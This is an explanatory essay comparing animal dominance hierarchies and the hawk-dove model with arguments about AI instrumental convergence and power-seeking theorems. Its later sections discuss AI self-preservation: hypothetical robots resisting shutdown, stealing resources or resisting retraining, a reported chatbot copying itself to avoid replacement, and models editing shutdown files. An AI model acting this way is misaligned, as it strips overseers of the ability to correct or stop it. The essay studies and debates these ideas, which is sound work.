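At the age of ten, the Norwegian Thorleif Schjelderup-Ebbe began to record which hens in a flock pecked which. He found he could rank them, from a hen that pecked all the others to one that all the others pecked. He published this "pecking order" in 1922, and biologists now call it a dominance hierarchy. *The centennial of the pecking order* (Strauss, Curley and colleagues, 2022) reviews the century of research that followed.

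Most researchers now use the biologist Carlos Drews's definition, under which one animal dominates another if it consistently wins their contests and the other yields by default instead of fighting back. Dominance is therefore a relation between two individuals, and a hierarchy is the pattern that many such relations form. A hen can dominate one neighbour and yield to another, and a hen that lives alone has no rank.

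A high rank does not show that an animal has a strong drive to dominate. Holme (2022), in *Universality out of order*, notes that when one hen pecked another, the pecking hen wasn't necessarily stronger, bigger or older. The two seemed to settle which would peck the other when they first met, and then stick to it. Chase and Lindquist (2016), in *The Fragility of Individual-Based Explanations of Social Hierarchies*, found that differences between individuals were not enough to explain the hierarchies that formed in small groups of hens and cichlid fish. Winning one contest makes an animal more likely to win the next, and losing has the opposite effect. In spotted hyenas and many Old World monkeys, the young inherit their mother's rank.

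Strauss and colleagues report that nearly all animal societies have some kind of hierarchy, including those of birds, primates and paper wasps. Some hierarchies are steep, meaning that top-ranked animals win almost every contest, while in others rank makes little difference. High rank often brings more food and more offspring, though not always, and winning and keeping it can harm the animal.

Hierarchies are weak or absent where animals have little to gain from them or can't enforce them. According to *Whither dominance?*, some groups of female gorillas seem to form hierarchies while others may not, and one all-male group had a clear leader but no clear order below him. Female Asian elephants keep splitting up and regrouping, so a female can leave instead of submitting to a dominant one. *Strategies of protected area use by Asian elephants* cites earlier work suggesting that this splitting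 and regrouping makes a hierarchy hard to enforce.

Ancestry seems to place few constraints on how dominance structures vary across mammals, according to *Toward an evolutionary ecology of (in)equality*. But in a comparison of 121 species, *The evolution of male–female dominance relations in primate societies* (Huchard, Kappeler and colleagues, 2025) found that closely related primates tend to have similar dominance relations between the sexes.

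### When fighting pays

Animals of the same species usually settle disputes with displays or pushing, and seldom injure each other seriously. The ethologist Konrad Lorenz thought they held back for the good of the species. In 1973 John Maynard Smith and George Price explained this restraint by the interests of each individual, using game theory, the mathematics of situations in which the best choice depends on what others do. Leimar and McNamara (2023) point out in *Game theory in biology* that the 1973 paper contains a different model from the hawk-dove model often attributed to it. Maynard Smith and Parker (1976) give a clear version of the hawk-dove model in *The Logic of Asymmetric Contests*.

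Two evenly matched animals want the same prize, which is worth *V* in fitness. A "hawk" fights until it wins or is injured, and an injury costs *C*. A "dove" only displays, and retreats if the other attacks. The average results are:

- A hawk that meets a hawk gets (*V* − *C*)/2, because it has an even chance of winning the prize or being injured.
- A hawk that meets a dove gets *V*, and the dove gets 0.
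- A dove that meets a dove gets *V*/2, because each has an even chance of winning.

If a share *p* of the population are hawks, a hawk can expect *p*(*V* − *C*)/2 + (1 − *p*)*V*, and a dove can expect (1 − *p*)*V*/2. Subtracting the second from the first gives the hawk's advantage:

(*V* − *pC*)/2.

When hawks are rare, this is positive and they spread. When they are common and injury costs more than the prize is worth, it is negative and they decline. The population is stable where the advantage is zero, at

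*p* = *V*/*C*.

If the prize is worth 2 and an injury subtracts 10, the stable share of hawks is 2/10, or 20%. A hawk then meets another hawk a fifth of the time and loses 4 on average, and meets a dove the rest of the time and gains 2. Its average gain is 0.2 × (−4) + 0.8 × 2 = 0.8. A dove gains 1 when it meets another dove and nothing when it meets a hawk, so its average gain is also 0.8 × 1 = 0.8. Only one encounter in 25 is a fight between two hawks. The population could equally consist of identical animals that each fight a fifth of the time.

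Everyone would be better off in a population of doves, where the average payoff is 1. But it isn't stable, because a single hawk would win 2 in every contest. *Rapid environmental change in games* shows that a more valuable prize can leave everyone worse off. If *C* stays at 10 and the prize rises from 5 to 9, the stable share of hawks goes from 50% to 90%, and the average payoff falls from 1.25 to 0.45.

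The model predicts that every animal will fight if the prize is worth more than the harm from injury. This helps explain why some animals fight without restraint. An animal with little reproductive value loses little if it is injured or killed. New honeybee queens fight to the death, even though they are probably relatives, because at most one of them can inherit the colony. Male fig wasps also fight dangerously over the females in their fig. Leimar and McNamara cite a comparison across species that found worse injuries where fewer females emerged in each fig and males therefore had to compete harder.

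Real opponents are seldom evenly matched. Maynard Smith and Parker showed that a difference in size, or in who arrived first, can settle a contest without a fight. Among speckled wood butterflies, ownership alone doesn't decide who wins a patch of sunlight. When an early experimenter caught a male in his patch and released him after another had moved in, the newcomer always won. But later observers found that males returning after a short absence usually won their patches back. Owners probably win more often because they are better fighters or have more to gain.

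An established ranking reduces fighting because the weaker animal knows how a fight would probably end. Aggression depends on the value of the prize, how harmful an injury would be and how rivals behave. A single fixed drive to dominate would not explain why one species fights to the death over a resource that another gives up after a display.

### Does intelligence bring a drive to dominate?

In *Thinking Does Not Imply Subjugating* (2015), the Harvard psychologist Steven Pinker argues that intelligence does not supply its own goals. He thinks people who fear domination by AI are projecting "a parochial alpha-male psychology" onto intelligence. In his view, despots exist because natural selection shaped testosterone-sensitive circuits in one species of primate. Zador and LeCun later made the same argument in Scientific American, writing that intelligence does not generate a drive to dominate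 "any more than horns do".

Among animals, intelligence is neither necessary for dominance hierarchies nor enough to produce them. Hens, cichlid fish and paper wasps all form hierarchies without being especially intelligent, while female Asian elephants are highly intelligent and have no clear hierarchy.

But intelligence could still matter in the way horns do. Horns affect what a ram can expect to gain from fighting, though they don't make him want to fight. In the hawk-dove model, an animal that can win with little risk of injury has a reason to fight more often. Intelligence could likewise let a system that already has a reason to want something get it with less effort or risk, by force or by other means.

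Pinker also suggests that AI might develop "along female lines", able to solve problems but with no desire to dominate. This is doubtful as a claim about females in general. Huchard and colleagues had data on contests between the sexes in 151 primate populations. Females won virtually all of them in 13% of the populations and males did in 17%, while neither sex strictly dominated in the other 70%. On average, females won 82% of these contests in solitary species and 92% in species that live in pairs. *Dominance hierarchies are structured similarly in females and males across primate groups* reports that the hierarchies females form among themselves are also similar to those males form. These findings weaken the link between dominance and maleness, but not Pinker's main claim that dominance is a product of selection.

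The figures for solitary primates also count against LeCun's orangutan example, because they show that animals that live alone still meet and that one side may regularly win.

Maarten Boudry repeats Pinker's argument in an essay for Human Progress, including his joke that women are an advanced intelligence that did not turn into "ruthless conquistadors". But Boudry adds in a footnote that women have a strong instinct for self-preservation and won't let others interfere with their goals. Women are therefore an example of intelligence without a drive to conquer, but not of intelligence without self-preservation or resistance to interference, which also worry AI researchers.

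Stuart Russell replied that LeCun and Zador were "completely missing the point" when they argued that nobody has to build emotions about rank into machines, because his coffee robot doesn't need such emotions.

Russell's reply depends on a distinction between dominance over rivals and control over resources. Dominance in Drews's sense requires at least two individuals that meet repeatedly, one of which learns to give way, but an animal can control a resource without any such relationship. When beavers dam a stream, they control where the water goes and may flood the burrows of other animals, but they hold no rank over those animals and never compete with them for the water. Russell calls the danger from superintelligent AI the "gorilla problem", because gorillas now depend on the decisions of a more intelligent species. Boudry sees this as another projection from evolved animals, but humans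 endangered gorillas largely by clearing forests for land and hunting for meat, not by trying to outrank them.

In the middle of the twentieth century, some primatologists measured dominance by access to food or mates. Strauss and colleagues recount that this caused confusion when researchers found that aggression, mating and access to food often didn't go together. An animal can get resources without dominating others, and dominance may bring it little benefit.

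Zador argued in reply to Russell that people think of killing as a solution because humans often resort to it, but that it is uncommon in nature and not very effective in the long run. He compared it to solving *x* + *y* = 4 with 642 and −638, which is correct but not a natural choice. He is largely right about rivals of the same species, since most of their contests end without serious injury. In the hawk-dove model, rivals hold back because an opponent that fights back could injure them. Predators don't hold back against prey that can't hurt them. Whether a powerful AI system would hold back for the same reason as rivals do depends on how much harm people could still do to it.

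Animals can also gain control without force. Huchard and colleagues distinguish dominance, which rests on coercion, from leverage, which comes from having something that others want and can't take by force. Female primates can have leverage over males because they control whether and when they mate. Skills and information can also provide leverage, so an AI system that people relied on for its expertise could have considerable leverage over them without any drive to dominate.

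## What instrumental convergence predicts without evolution

The means-end argument does not depend on evidence from animals. The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro and the philosopher Nick Bostrom developed it using examples of harmless-sounding goals, such as playing chess and making paperclips.

### Omohundro's chess robot

Omohundro (2008) begins *The Basic AI Drives* with a robot that plays chess, and claims that it will be dangerous unless its designers take great care. He summarised the reasoning in a talk that March, transcribed in *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009). The robot has a utility function that scores each outcome by how desirable it is, and here the score depends only on chess. If someone unplugs the robot, it plays no more games, so that outcome scores very low. A robot that can foresee being unplugged and can prevent it scores higher by doing so.

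The same reasoning applies to resources. In *Rational agents have universal drives* (Omohundro, 2013), a chess-playing robot would benefit from more computing power and from money for chess books and tutors. Its utility function assigns no penalty to theft, so breaking into computers and robbing banks would be acceptable ways to get them. The robot would also resist being made to play checkers in addition to chess, because it would then play less chess.

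Omohundro calls these tendencies drives and says that a system will act on them unless something explicitly contradicts them. He therefore thinks designers can counter them, for example by adding concern for others to the utility function. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, avoids the word "drive" because it suggests an inner urge. His example is that nobody has a drive to file a tax return, even though filing one helps people pursue almost any other goal.

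Omohundro argues that the robot would maximise a utility function because an agent whose choices don't fit one can lose resources for nothing, even by its own standards. For example, suppose an agent prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis. If it pays $10 for each move to a city it likes better, after three moves it is back where it started and $30 poorer.

Omohundro mentions evolution only at this point in the talk, as an aside. Competing species exploit each other's irrational behaviour, and natural selection tends to remove it, much as economic competition does. He argued that an AI able to redesign itself would go further, because it could look for its own weaknesses before anyone exploited them. The argument therefore works equally well whether an agent becomes rational through natural selection or in another way, such as redesigning itself.

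The assumption of rationality is still open to doubt. Bostrom notes that an agent can hold some inconsistent beliefs at little risk if it doesn't expect to meet anyone who would exploit them, or if it refuses to bet. A system could stay inconsistent for a long time, which would make its behaviour harder to predict from its goal.

### Bostrom's thesis, premise by premise

Bostrom warns against expecting AI systems to have evolved motives. Like Boudry and Friederich, he would expect such motives in an intelligent alien, but an artificial mind need not care about food, injury or offspring for their own sake. According to his "orthogonality thesis", more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal. A similar idea reassured LeCun and Zador in 2019, but it does not reassure Bostrom, because he thinks agents with very different goals would have reasons to pursue the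 same means.

His argument for self-preservation, which he repeated in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, has two explicit premises:

1. The agent has a final goal that extends some way into the future.
2. If the agent still exists then, it can often make the goal more likely to succeed.

It follows that the agent has an instrumental reason to keep existing. To predict that it will act on this reason, we need three more premises, which Bostrom partly discusses:

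3. Nothing else would pursue the goal as well in the agent's absence.
4. The agent is intelligent enough to recognise the reason.
5. No stronger reason outweighs it.

None of the five mentions natural selection. Stuart Russell summarizes the core of the argument in his best-known line, "You can't fetch coffee if you're dead," which Boudry quotes in an essay for Human Progress.

The third premise is doubtful for software. A program can make exact copies of itself, so the survival of one running copy may matter little. Bostrom concludes that preserving the goal is in a sense more fundamental than preserving the agent. Omohundro thinks each copy would still usually protect itself, because it can be surer of its own commitment to the goal than of the others'. Southan, Ward and Semler argue in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* (2025) that instrumental rationality does not require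 an agent to preserve its goals. If they are right, the chess robot could let people teach it checkers without being irrational, but it would still have a reason to avoid being unplugged as long as its goal was to play chess.

The second premise also needs an account of what it means to "promote" a goal, or make it more likely, as Sharadin points out in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*. One natural account compares the goal's chances with what they would otherwise have been, so the result depends on the alternative. A robot's staying on promotes the goal of fetching coffee if nobody else would fetch it, but may not if a better robot would take over.

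Bostrom argues that even an agent with narrow interests could use a great many resources. An agent that cared only about its home planet could use the resources of other star systems to defend that planet and work out how best to run it. In another of his examples, an agent that wants exactly 32 paperclips could make them and then keep using resources to check the count, because each check makes success slightly more certain. This assumes that acquiring the resources requires no sacrifice that matters to the agent and that it has nothing better to do. He also says that expansion may not be worthwhile for an agent that lacks technology for expanding with few resources or faces equally powerful competitors.

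### The smallest formal case

Alex Turner had complained that the Facebook debate ignored how likely power-seeking is to be optimal, and he tried to answer that question mathematically. In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) use the same kind of model as Russell's coffee robot, in which the possible situations are called states. But they leave the rewards unspecified and ask which action would be best under most possible sets of rewards.

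In the smallest useful case, the agent has to choose between "off" and "on". "Off" leads to one outcome, and "on" lets it choose any of three. Whichever outcome it reaches is permanent, and nothing else matters to it. Suppose that we draw a reward for each of the four outcomes independently from the same distribution, with no ties. Each outcome is equally likely to have the highest reward, so the best one lies behind "on" with probability 3/4. If *n* outcomes lie behind "on", the probability is

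*n*/(*n* + 1),

which is 99% when *n* is 99. The agent has no preference for staying on as such. It stays on because the thing it wants most is usually there.

The theorems hold without random draws. Any four different rewards, such as 10, 4, 2 and 1, can be assigned to the four outcomes in 24 ways. The 10 falls on "off" in six of these and on one of the outcomes behind "on" in the other 18. Turner and colleagues use "most reward functions" in this sense. They shuffle a set of rewards among the states in every possible way and count how many of the results favour each action.

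The proof relies on a symmetry. Swapping the "off" outcome with one of the outcomes reachable through "on" turns every assignment that favours "off" into one that favours "on". So at least as many assignments favour "on", and the two remaining outcomes make the number strictly larger. In larger environments, the proof works when the options available after one action contain a copy of the options available after the other. "Most" can then mean anything from a bare majority to nearly all assignments.

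Turner and colleagues study instrumental convergence in the video game Pac-Man. If the player moves left in one position, a ghost kills it and the game ends. If it goes elsewhere, thousands of different long-run outcomes remain open. They keep the rules of the game but replace the score with arbitrary rewards, and for most of these the best policy avoids the ghost. This holds for an agent that maximizes its average reward over an unlimited time, but an agent that maximizes only the reward from its next step has no such tendency, because the number of later options doesn't affect that reward.

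The result treats shutdown as a single state that the agent can't leave, but in reality the world continues after a robot stops, and another robot may still fetch the coffee. The symmetry argument therefore fits Bostrom's third premise but is less informative about goals that other agents will also pursue.

### Two ways to measure power

Turner and colleagues define power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals. They measure it by the best reward an agent can expect from a given state onwards, averaged over many reward functions. If rewards are spread evenly between 0 and 1, an agent that is switched off gets 0.5 on average, while an agent that can choose among three outcomes gets the best of three draws, which averages 0.75.

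An older measure counts options directly. In 2005 Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv, who had organisms in mind as well as machines, proposed *empowerment*. It measures how much information an agent's actions can carry into what it will later sense. When every action has one certain result, this is the logarithm of the number of different sensor states the agent can reach. With logarithms to base 2, the unit is the bit. "On" then has an empowerment of

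log₂(3) ≈ 1.58 bits,

and "off" has log₂(1) = 0. A dead animal also has an empowerment of zero, so an animal that kept its empowerment high would avoid death without having survival as a goal. Although organisms helped to inspire the measure, its definition doesn't refer to fitness or selection.

A drawback of empowerment is that someone must choose how many steps to look ahead. Turner and colleagues describe an environment in which the empowerment value depends on whether that number is odd or even.

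On either measure, having more power is not always best. Turner and colleagues give an example with two routes, where the first keeps three final outcomes open and the second keeps only two of them. The first route gives the agent more power (0.75 against 0.67), but the second is best for two thirds of the reward functions, because the first is a detour unless the agent wants the third outcome.

### Real goals are not random draws

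The share of reward functions that favour an action is not the probability that a real system will have one of them, because developers choose goals deliberately. They might choose one of the six assignments that favour "off". Shuffling rewards also produces many goals that nobody would give a machine, such as pouring coffee on the floor. Turner and colleagues accept that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, but reply that it may be hard to find one that doesn't encourage harmful power-seeking.

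Developers' deliberate choice of goals could also favor staying on. People build AI systems to do tasks, and most tasks require the system to be running, so a developer who thinks only about the task will rarely pick a goal that the system achieves best by being off. A developer who also thinks about shutdown may add a reward for complying with it. Whether staying on is still the better option then depends on how that reward compares with the value of the task.

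Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, assumes for the sake of argument that an agent's goals are random and asks how much of Bostrom's list follows. He finds that instrumental rationality makes an agent more likely to choose options that leave less to chance, preserve its desires, and give it more choices later. These biases can conflict. Resisting shutdown may give an agent more choices later if it succeeds, but accepting shutdown leaves less to chance. When a critic raised a particular decision, Gallow replied that he had no idea which bias would be stronger.

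Other critics objected to the way he assigned probabilities to desires. He replied that he had picked the most natural distribution he could find, and asked which one they would use instead. It is fair to ask both sides this, because any claim that an AI system probably will or probably won't seek power relies on some view of which goals are likely. Evidence about how developers specify goals, and how training affects them, would be more useful here than another theorem about arbitrary rewards.

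### Trained systems are not optimal

The theorems describe optimal policies in finite environments that the agent can fully observe. Real systems often act on partial information, and in complicated environments even superhuman ones are rarely optimal. Turner and colleagues say their results don't prove that superintelligent AI will seek power.

An option is no use to an agent that can't find it. Most people could in principle write down the winning lottery numbers, but we wouldn't normally say they have the power to win. If the agent in the on/off example knows how to reach only one of the three outcomes that "on" allows, the chance that "on" leads to the best outcome it knows of falls from 3/4 to 1/2. A limited agent may even do better with the choice that allows fewer outcomes, if it can find more of those than of the others.

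Several later results relax the assumption of optimality. A theorem in Turner's *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) extends the power-seeking result from optimal policies to near-optimal ones. In *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), Turner and Prasad Tadepalli drop the assumption altogether and argue that it is enough if changing a system's target reliably changes what it steers towards. For instance, suppose an agent picks the best of the four outcomes 70% of the time and otherwise flips a coin between "off" and "on". It then chooses "on" with probability 0.7 × 0.75 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.675, which is lower than 3/4 but still well above half.

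These results are about a range of possible agents. In a forum discussion, Elstner agreed with a critic that this is weaker than showing that a particular trained agent will probably seek power, but cited work by DeepMind researcher Victoria Krakovna as more direct support. Krakovna and János Kramár assumed in 2023 that a trained agent learns one of the goals consistent with its rewards in training. These goals match in situations that came up in training but can differ in new ones. If the agent meets a new situation in which it can avoid shutdown, an argument similar to the shuffling of rewards suggests that it probably will. Their proof needs simplifying assumptions, including that training gives the agent a goal. Whether it does depends on what the training rewards.

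### How much power is worth seeking

An agent that would benefit from more power may not benefit much. In *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (Thorstad, 2024), the philosopher David Thorstad criticised the formal results. He turned to the wider argument in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026), where he argues that the prediction of AI disempowering humanity needs a strong version of instrumental convergence, and that none of the leading defences of instrumental convergence establishes a version that is strong enough.

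The on/off example shows how large the gap can be. With rewards spread evenly between 0 and 1, the best of *n* outcomes is worth *n*/(*n* + 1) on average. Going from 3 outcomes to 7 raises this from 0.75 to 0.875, but going from 99 to 199 raises it only from 0.99 to 0.995, so an agent with 99 options should give up at most 0.005 in reward for another hundred. Most reward functions still favour having more options, but the benefit has almost disappeared, much as a small bird gains little from a fourth half gram of fat.

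This depends on rewards having an upper limit. Suppose instead that they follow an exponential distribution with an average of 1, in which very large rewards are rare but possible. Doubling the number of outcomes then raises the reward of the best one by about 0.7 on average, however many the agent already has. Each doubling requires twice as many new outcomes as the last, so the value of a single extra outcome still falls, but doubling them again is always worth something if the agent can do it with little effort.

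In *Will Artificial Agents Pursue Power by Default?* (2025), the philosopher Christian Tarsney found some truth in the claim that power is useful for a wide range of goals. But he doubted that the claim predicts much, because we can't always rank an agent's options by power without knowing what the agent wants. A laboratory and a fleet of ships, for example, make different things possible, and neither gives more power for every purpose. He thought the claim more predictive for agents with a good chance of near-absolute power, since an agent that controls everything can have both the laboratory and the ships.

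### Fetching coffee without seizing anything

Melanie Mitchell objects that people don't behave like Russell's robot. Someone who goes to get coffee takes small precautions, such as bringing money and waiting for cars to pass. They stop there because further precautions would gain them almost nothing, seizing the café could send them to prison, and they care about other people and have other plans for the day. The conditional version of instrumental convergence predicts the same behaviour, so Mitchell's example counts only against the view that any intelligent agent with a goal will seize whatever might help.

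Omohundro would probably agree that ordinary people are a bad model for his robot. He compares the robot to a human sociopath fixated on chess, and says that laws usually keep real sociopaths from causing harm. His prediction therefore applies to agents with simple goals and few obstacles. Mitchell can fairly reply that nobody has shown that advanced AI systems will be like that.

Mitchell suggests in Quanta Magazine that people model their fears of AI on corporations, and cites the writer Ted Chiang's idea that it is really big corporations that pursue a single goal regardless of the consequences. But corporations give the instrumental convergence thesis some support. They build up reserves and resist regulators because doing so helps them make money, even though natural selection did not give them a survival instinct. This support is limited because the people who run companies did evolve,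 and a kind of selection also acts on companies, since those that fail to protect themselves tend to disappear.

Much like Heylighen, Ezequiel Di Paolo, a cognitive scientist interviewed in the same essay, thinks a system can care about its survival only if it has a body it must constantly maintain. He adds that survival would be such a system's most basic concern, so it would not put someone else's task first. Di Paolo may be right about what caring requires, but Russell's robot can press the button without caring about anything.

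### Goals with conditions and deadlines

Boudry objects that instrumental convergence treats AI systems too much like evolved organisms. None of its premises mentions evolution, but he is criticizing the assumption that an AI system will have goals that persist from one situation to the next, as an animal's do. A chess program in some sense tries to win, yet it won't resist if someone switches it off one move before checkmate. Its "goal" applies only to the game, or even only to the current move.

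He proposes that developers give AI systems goals that apply only while the system is running and that remain subject to further instructions. The wording matters, because a robot whose goal is to win as many games as possible while it is running can win more by running for longer, so it has a reason to stay on. A deadline is safer, because a robot that has to win as many games as possible by six o'clock has no reason to run after six, though it still has a reason to avoid being switched off at five. A goal of carrying out the latest instruction, including an instruction to stop, would remove that reason too, if the system really has that goal.

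Boudry also suggests a rule that any resistance to shutdown sets the reward to zero. In the coffee example, a robot that doesn't resist has an expected reward of 1 − *p*, where *p* is the chance that someone switches it off. If resistance always works, but people detect it with probability *d* and then apply the rule, a robot that resists has an expected reward of 1 − *d*. The rule therefore works only if people are more likely to detect resistance than to switch the robot off. They would also have to decide what counts as resistance. Cutting a power cable clearly would, but it is less clear whether persuading the operator that this is a bad moment to stop would too.

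Boudry's proposals show that instrumental convergence is not inevitable, and he is right that it would be foolish to build a system that resists its own maker. But they don't show that developers will avoid building one by accident. In *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation*, Chin (2026) explains that this could be difficult because people want an agent on a long project to keep going when it meets obstacles, and an agent that has learned to get around them may treat a shutdown order as one more obstacle.

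### When the prediction is strongest

The coffee robot's decision can be extended to cover most of these objections. Let *p* be the chance that someone will interrupt the system and *q* the chance that it can prevent this if it tries. Let *L* be how much its goal would lose from the interruption, and *c* how much the goal would lose from the attempt, through wasted effort or retaliation, for example. The system then has a reason to resist when

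*p* × *q* × *L* > *c*.

In Russell's robot example, *q* and *L* are both 1. *L* plays much the same role as an animal's reproductive value, because it measures what the system could still achieve by continuing to operate.

A long horizon raises both *p* and *L*. If there is a 1% chance each day that someone will stop the system, the chance of its being stopped during a task is 1% for a one-day task and about 97% for a one-year task. Stopping the longer task usually also leaves more unfinished. An unsaturated goal, one where more is always better, such as making money, keeps *L* from shrinking as the system succeeds. But *L* is small if another system would continue the work.

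There must also be a real chance of interruption. If *p* is close to zero, even a trivial *c* makes resistance pointless. And the system must be able to prevent the interruption. The chess program can only make moves on a board, so *q* is zero however important the game is. Chin likewise traces self-preserving behaviour to a goal combined with access to tools and awareness of the situation. Preventing an interruption doesn't necessarily take great intelligence. If the command that stops a program is in a file that the program can edit, as in some experiments on current models, *q* may be close to 1.

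## What an evolved drive can show about AI

Russell's coffee robot would press the button because it had worked out what might happen if it didn't. A spider or a rat protects itself without any such reasoning. People say that all three "want to survive", and the argument from organisms is persuasive partly because using the same phrase for all of them makes this difference easy to miss.

### Three meanings of "wanting to survive"

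Sometimes the phrase describes a lineage. Seeds with thick coats survive fires that kill seeds with thin ones, so after many fires most seeds in the ground have thick coats. This is selection for survival, and it doesn't require the seeds to want anything.

Sometimes the phrase describes an animal's motives. A hungry rat looks for food and a frightened one freezes, and neither needs to believe it would otherwise die. Heylighen uses the theorist Donald Campbell's term for such mechanisms, "vicarious selectors", because they screen an animal's actions before natural selection does. For example, a bitter taste makes an animal spit out a berry that might have poisoned it. Over generations, selection for survival produces these motives, but the animal acts on the motive itself.

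The phrase "instrumental goal" can also describe a conclusion that an agent has reached. A novelist who is at peace with dying may still take her heart pills because she has inferred that she needs to stay alive to finish her last book. Once the book is done, she no longer has that reason. Survival is an instrumental goal that the agent itself holds only when the agent has reached such a conclusion.

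| | Who or what has it | What it requires | When it lapses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection for survival | A lineage | Inherited differences in how well variants survive | When survival stops adding to fitness |
| A motive to survive | An animal | A mechanism such as hunger or fear | When the animal is fed or safe, until the next time |
| An inferred need to survive | A planner | A goal and a forecast | When the planner reaches or abandons the goal |

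A body's tendency to maintain itself and a person's desire to survive can change independently. In *Self-Concern Across Scales*, Sims (2022) defines "self-concern" as a system's tendency to return to states in which it can keep maintaining itself, and stresses that this involves no beliefs or desires. In old age the body's systems gradually get worse at returning to those states, while the person may care about survival as much as ever.

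Bostrom notes that people usually value their survival for its own sake, but that an artificial agent need not. Geoffrey Hinton's remarks blur this distinction. In a lecture at the Royal Institution in London in July 2025, he described a chatbot that, by his account, had copied itself to avoid being replaced, and said of such systems, "They want to survive like we do." But his argument in Quanta Magazine treats survival as a subgoal. If that is the explanation, these systems, unlike most people, want to survive only as a means to other goals.

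### Is an evolved drive a case of convergence?

Bostrom's thesis is about "a wide range of final goals and a wide range of situations". Organisms cover the range of situations extremely well, with ways of staying alive in hot springs, in deserts and on the ocean floor. But natural selection favors the same thing in all of them, their contribution to later generations. If fitness stands in for the goal, organisms are examples of one goal pursued in millions of different situations. They therefore can't show what happens when the goals differ, which is the part of the thesis that matters for machines built to trade shares or fetch coffee.

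Animals' goals differ, as when a spider builds a web and a salmon swims upstream, but they are a narrow sample of possible goals because selection kept each of these dispositions for adding to fitness. Bostrom imagines a machine whose only goal is to count the grains of sand on Boracay, an island in the Philippines. Animals that counted sand instead of eating would have left no descendants, so the animals biologists can study don't include any with such a goal.

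The evolutionary record offers more evidence on another part of Bostrom's thesis. As Thorstad points out, Bostrom moves from the claim that something would be useful for an agent's goals to the claim that the agent is likely to pursue it. In evolution, usefulness led to pursuit without any foresight. Survival was useful for reproduction, and small inherited changes produced animals that pursue food and safety for their own sake. Hunger is one clear case, which is enough to prove that a step-by-step process scored on one outcome can produce agents that want the things that help achieve it.

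The evolved drive for self-preservation does not show how often such drives arise. It evolved because animals that die before breeding leave no offspring. Training could give a model a similar motive only if the model's continued existence, or something closely tied to it, affected its score.

### How much the record should change anyone's mind

Evidence supports a hypothesis if it is more likely when the hypothesis is true than when it is false. If a restaurant on a street with ten others is full every Saturday, that is a good reason to think it serves good food. But the only restaurant for fifty miles would be full whether or not the food was good, so the crowd there gives us little reason to think it is.

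Bayes' rule, named after the eighteenth-century English minister Thomas Bayes, puts numbers on this. It starts with a prior, the probability that someone gives to the hypothesis before seeing the evidence. It also needs two likelihoods, which are the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true and its probability if the hypothesis is false. The new probability is

(prior × likelihood if true) / (prior × likelihood if true + (1 − prior) × likelihood if false).

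Suppose someone gives a 30% prior to the hypothesis that optimisation tends to produce survival drives even when the process does not score survival directly. They then learn that practically all organisms have survival drives in the broad sense. We would expect this if the hypothesis is true, so we can assume a likelihood of 0.99. But we would also expect it if the hypothesis is false, because natural selection removes lineages that fail to keep themselves alive, so we can assume a likelihood of 0.95 in that case.

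In a set of 1,000 imagined worlds, the hypothesis is true in 300, and organisms have survival drives in 297 of those. It is false in the other 700, and organisms have survival drives in 665 of those. The hypothesis is therefore true in 297 of the 962 worlds where organisms have these drives, or about 31%. Seeing survival drives throughout the living world raises this person's probability for the hypothesis only from 30% to about 31%.

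By contrast, an observation that is three times as likely if the hypothesis is true, with likelihoods of 0.6 and 0.2, would appear in 180 of the 300 worlds where the hypothesis is true and 140 of the 700 where it is false. It would raise the probability of the hypothesis from 30% to 180/320, or about 56%. Such an observation has to come from a case where survival matters less to the score than usual, so that selection for survival no longer explains the drive by itself. Studies of animals under relaxed selection may provide some observations of this kind.

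Failing to find a discriminating observation can also count against the hypothesis. In this case, the probability of looking for it and not finding it is 0.4 if the hypothesis is true and 0.8 if it is false, so a negative result lowers the probability of the hypothesis from 30% to about 18%. Anyone who would have treated a positive result as support has to accept this drop.

All these numbers are invented, and a defender of the analogy could dispute the 0.95. If direct selection had only a 50% chance of producing survival drives across the living world, the same record would raise the probability to about 46%. But a chance that low is hard to believe, because whatever fails to survive and reproduce disappears under selection. The defender would do better to argue for a higher prior, but the reasons would have to come from outside the animal record, such as from means-end reasoning.

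### Why a million species are not a million tests

The number of species could make up for the weakness of the evidence from each if every species were a separate test. With likelihoods of 0.99 and 0.95, a hundred such tests would raise the probability from 30% to 96%.

But the species are not separate tests. The likelihood of 0.95 leaves a 5% doubt about whether direct selection is strong enough to produce survival drives on its own. That question is about natural selection in general, so the answer is much the same for beetles as for birds. Once evidence from a few species has settled it, evidence from the next million adds almost nothing.

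Species also inherit traits from shared ancestors. *Lessons from Convergent Evolution for AI Alignment* gives the example of hooves, which it says many animals have because of a common ancestor. The number of hooved animals therefore shows only that hooves do no great harm. Sharks and dolphins are better evidence of convergence, because they evolved streamlined bodies separately from ancestors that looked very different. A trait is convergent only if it has several separate origins. Survival responses in the broad sense may have had only one, since the common ancestor of all living things probably had ways of coping with heat or starvation. More specific defences, such as the toxins in plants and the threat-detecting circuits in animals, arose later and separately.

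Even counting how many times a trait evolved is difficult. Trees are scattered across the plant family tree as if they had evolved many times, but *Contingency*, a follow-up post, notes in a footnote that the same pattern could result if trees evolved once and most lineages then lost the trait. A single origin also doesn't prove that a trait was a fluke. In the discussion below *Contingency*, one participant agrees that a trait may arise only once because the first organisms to have it then take all the opportunities for it.

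Seeing only the lineages that lasted creates a further bias. Suppose a million lineages begin, and 1% of them have a survival drive. In each period, 90% of the lineages with the drive persist, but only half of those without it. After 20 periods, about 1,200 lineages with the drive remain, and about one without. A biologist arriving then would find the drive in almost every lineage, even though 99% of lineages began without it.

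The 1% is the relevant figure for AI because it measures how often a process that scores something other than survival produces a survival drive, before any filter has removed the systems that lack one. We can't infer this share from the survivors, since they would look much the same if it had been 10% or 50%. This is the main reason for setting the likelihood as high as 0.95 when the hypothesis is false, so we shouldn't discount the record for it again.

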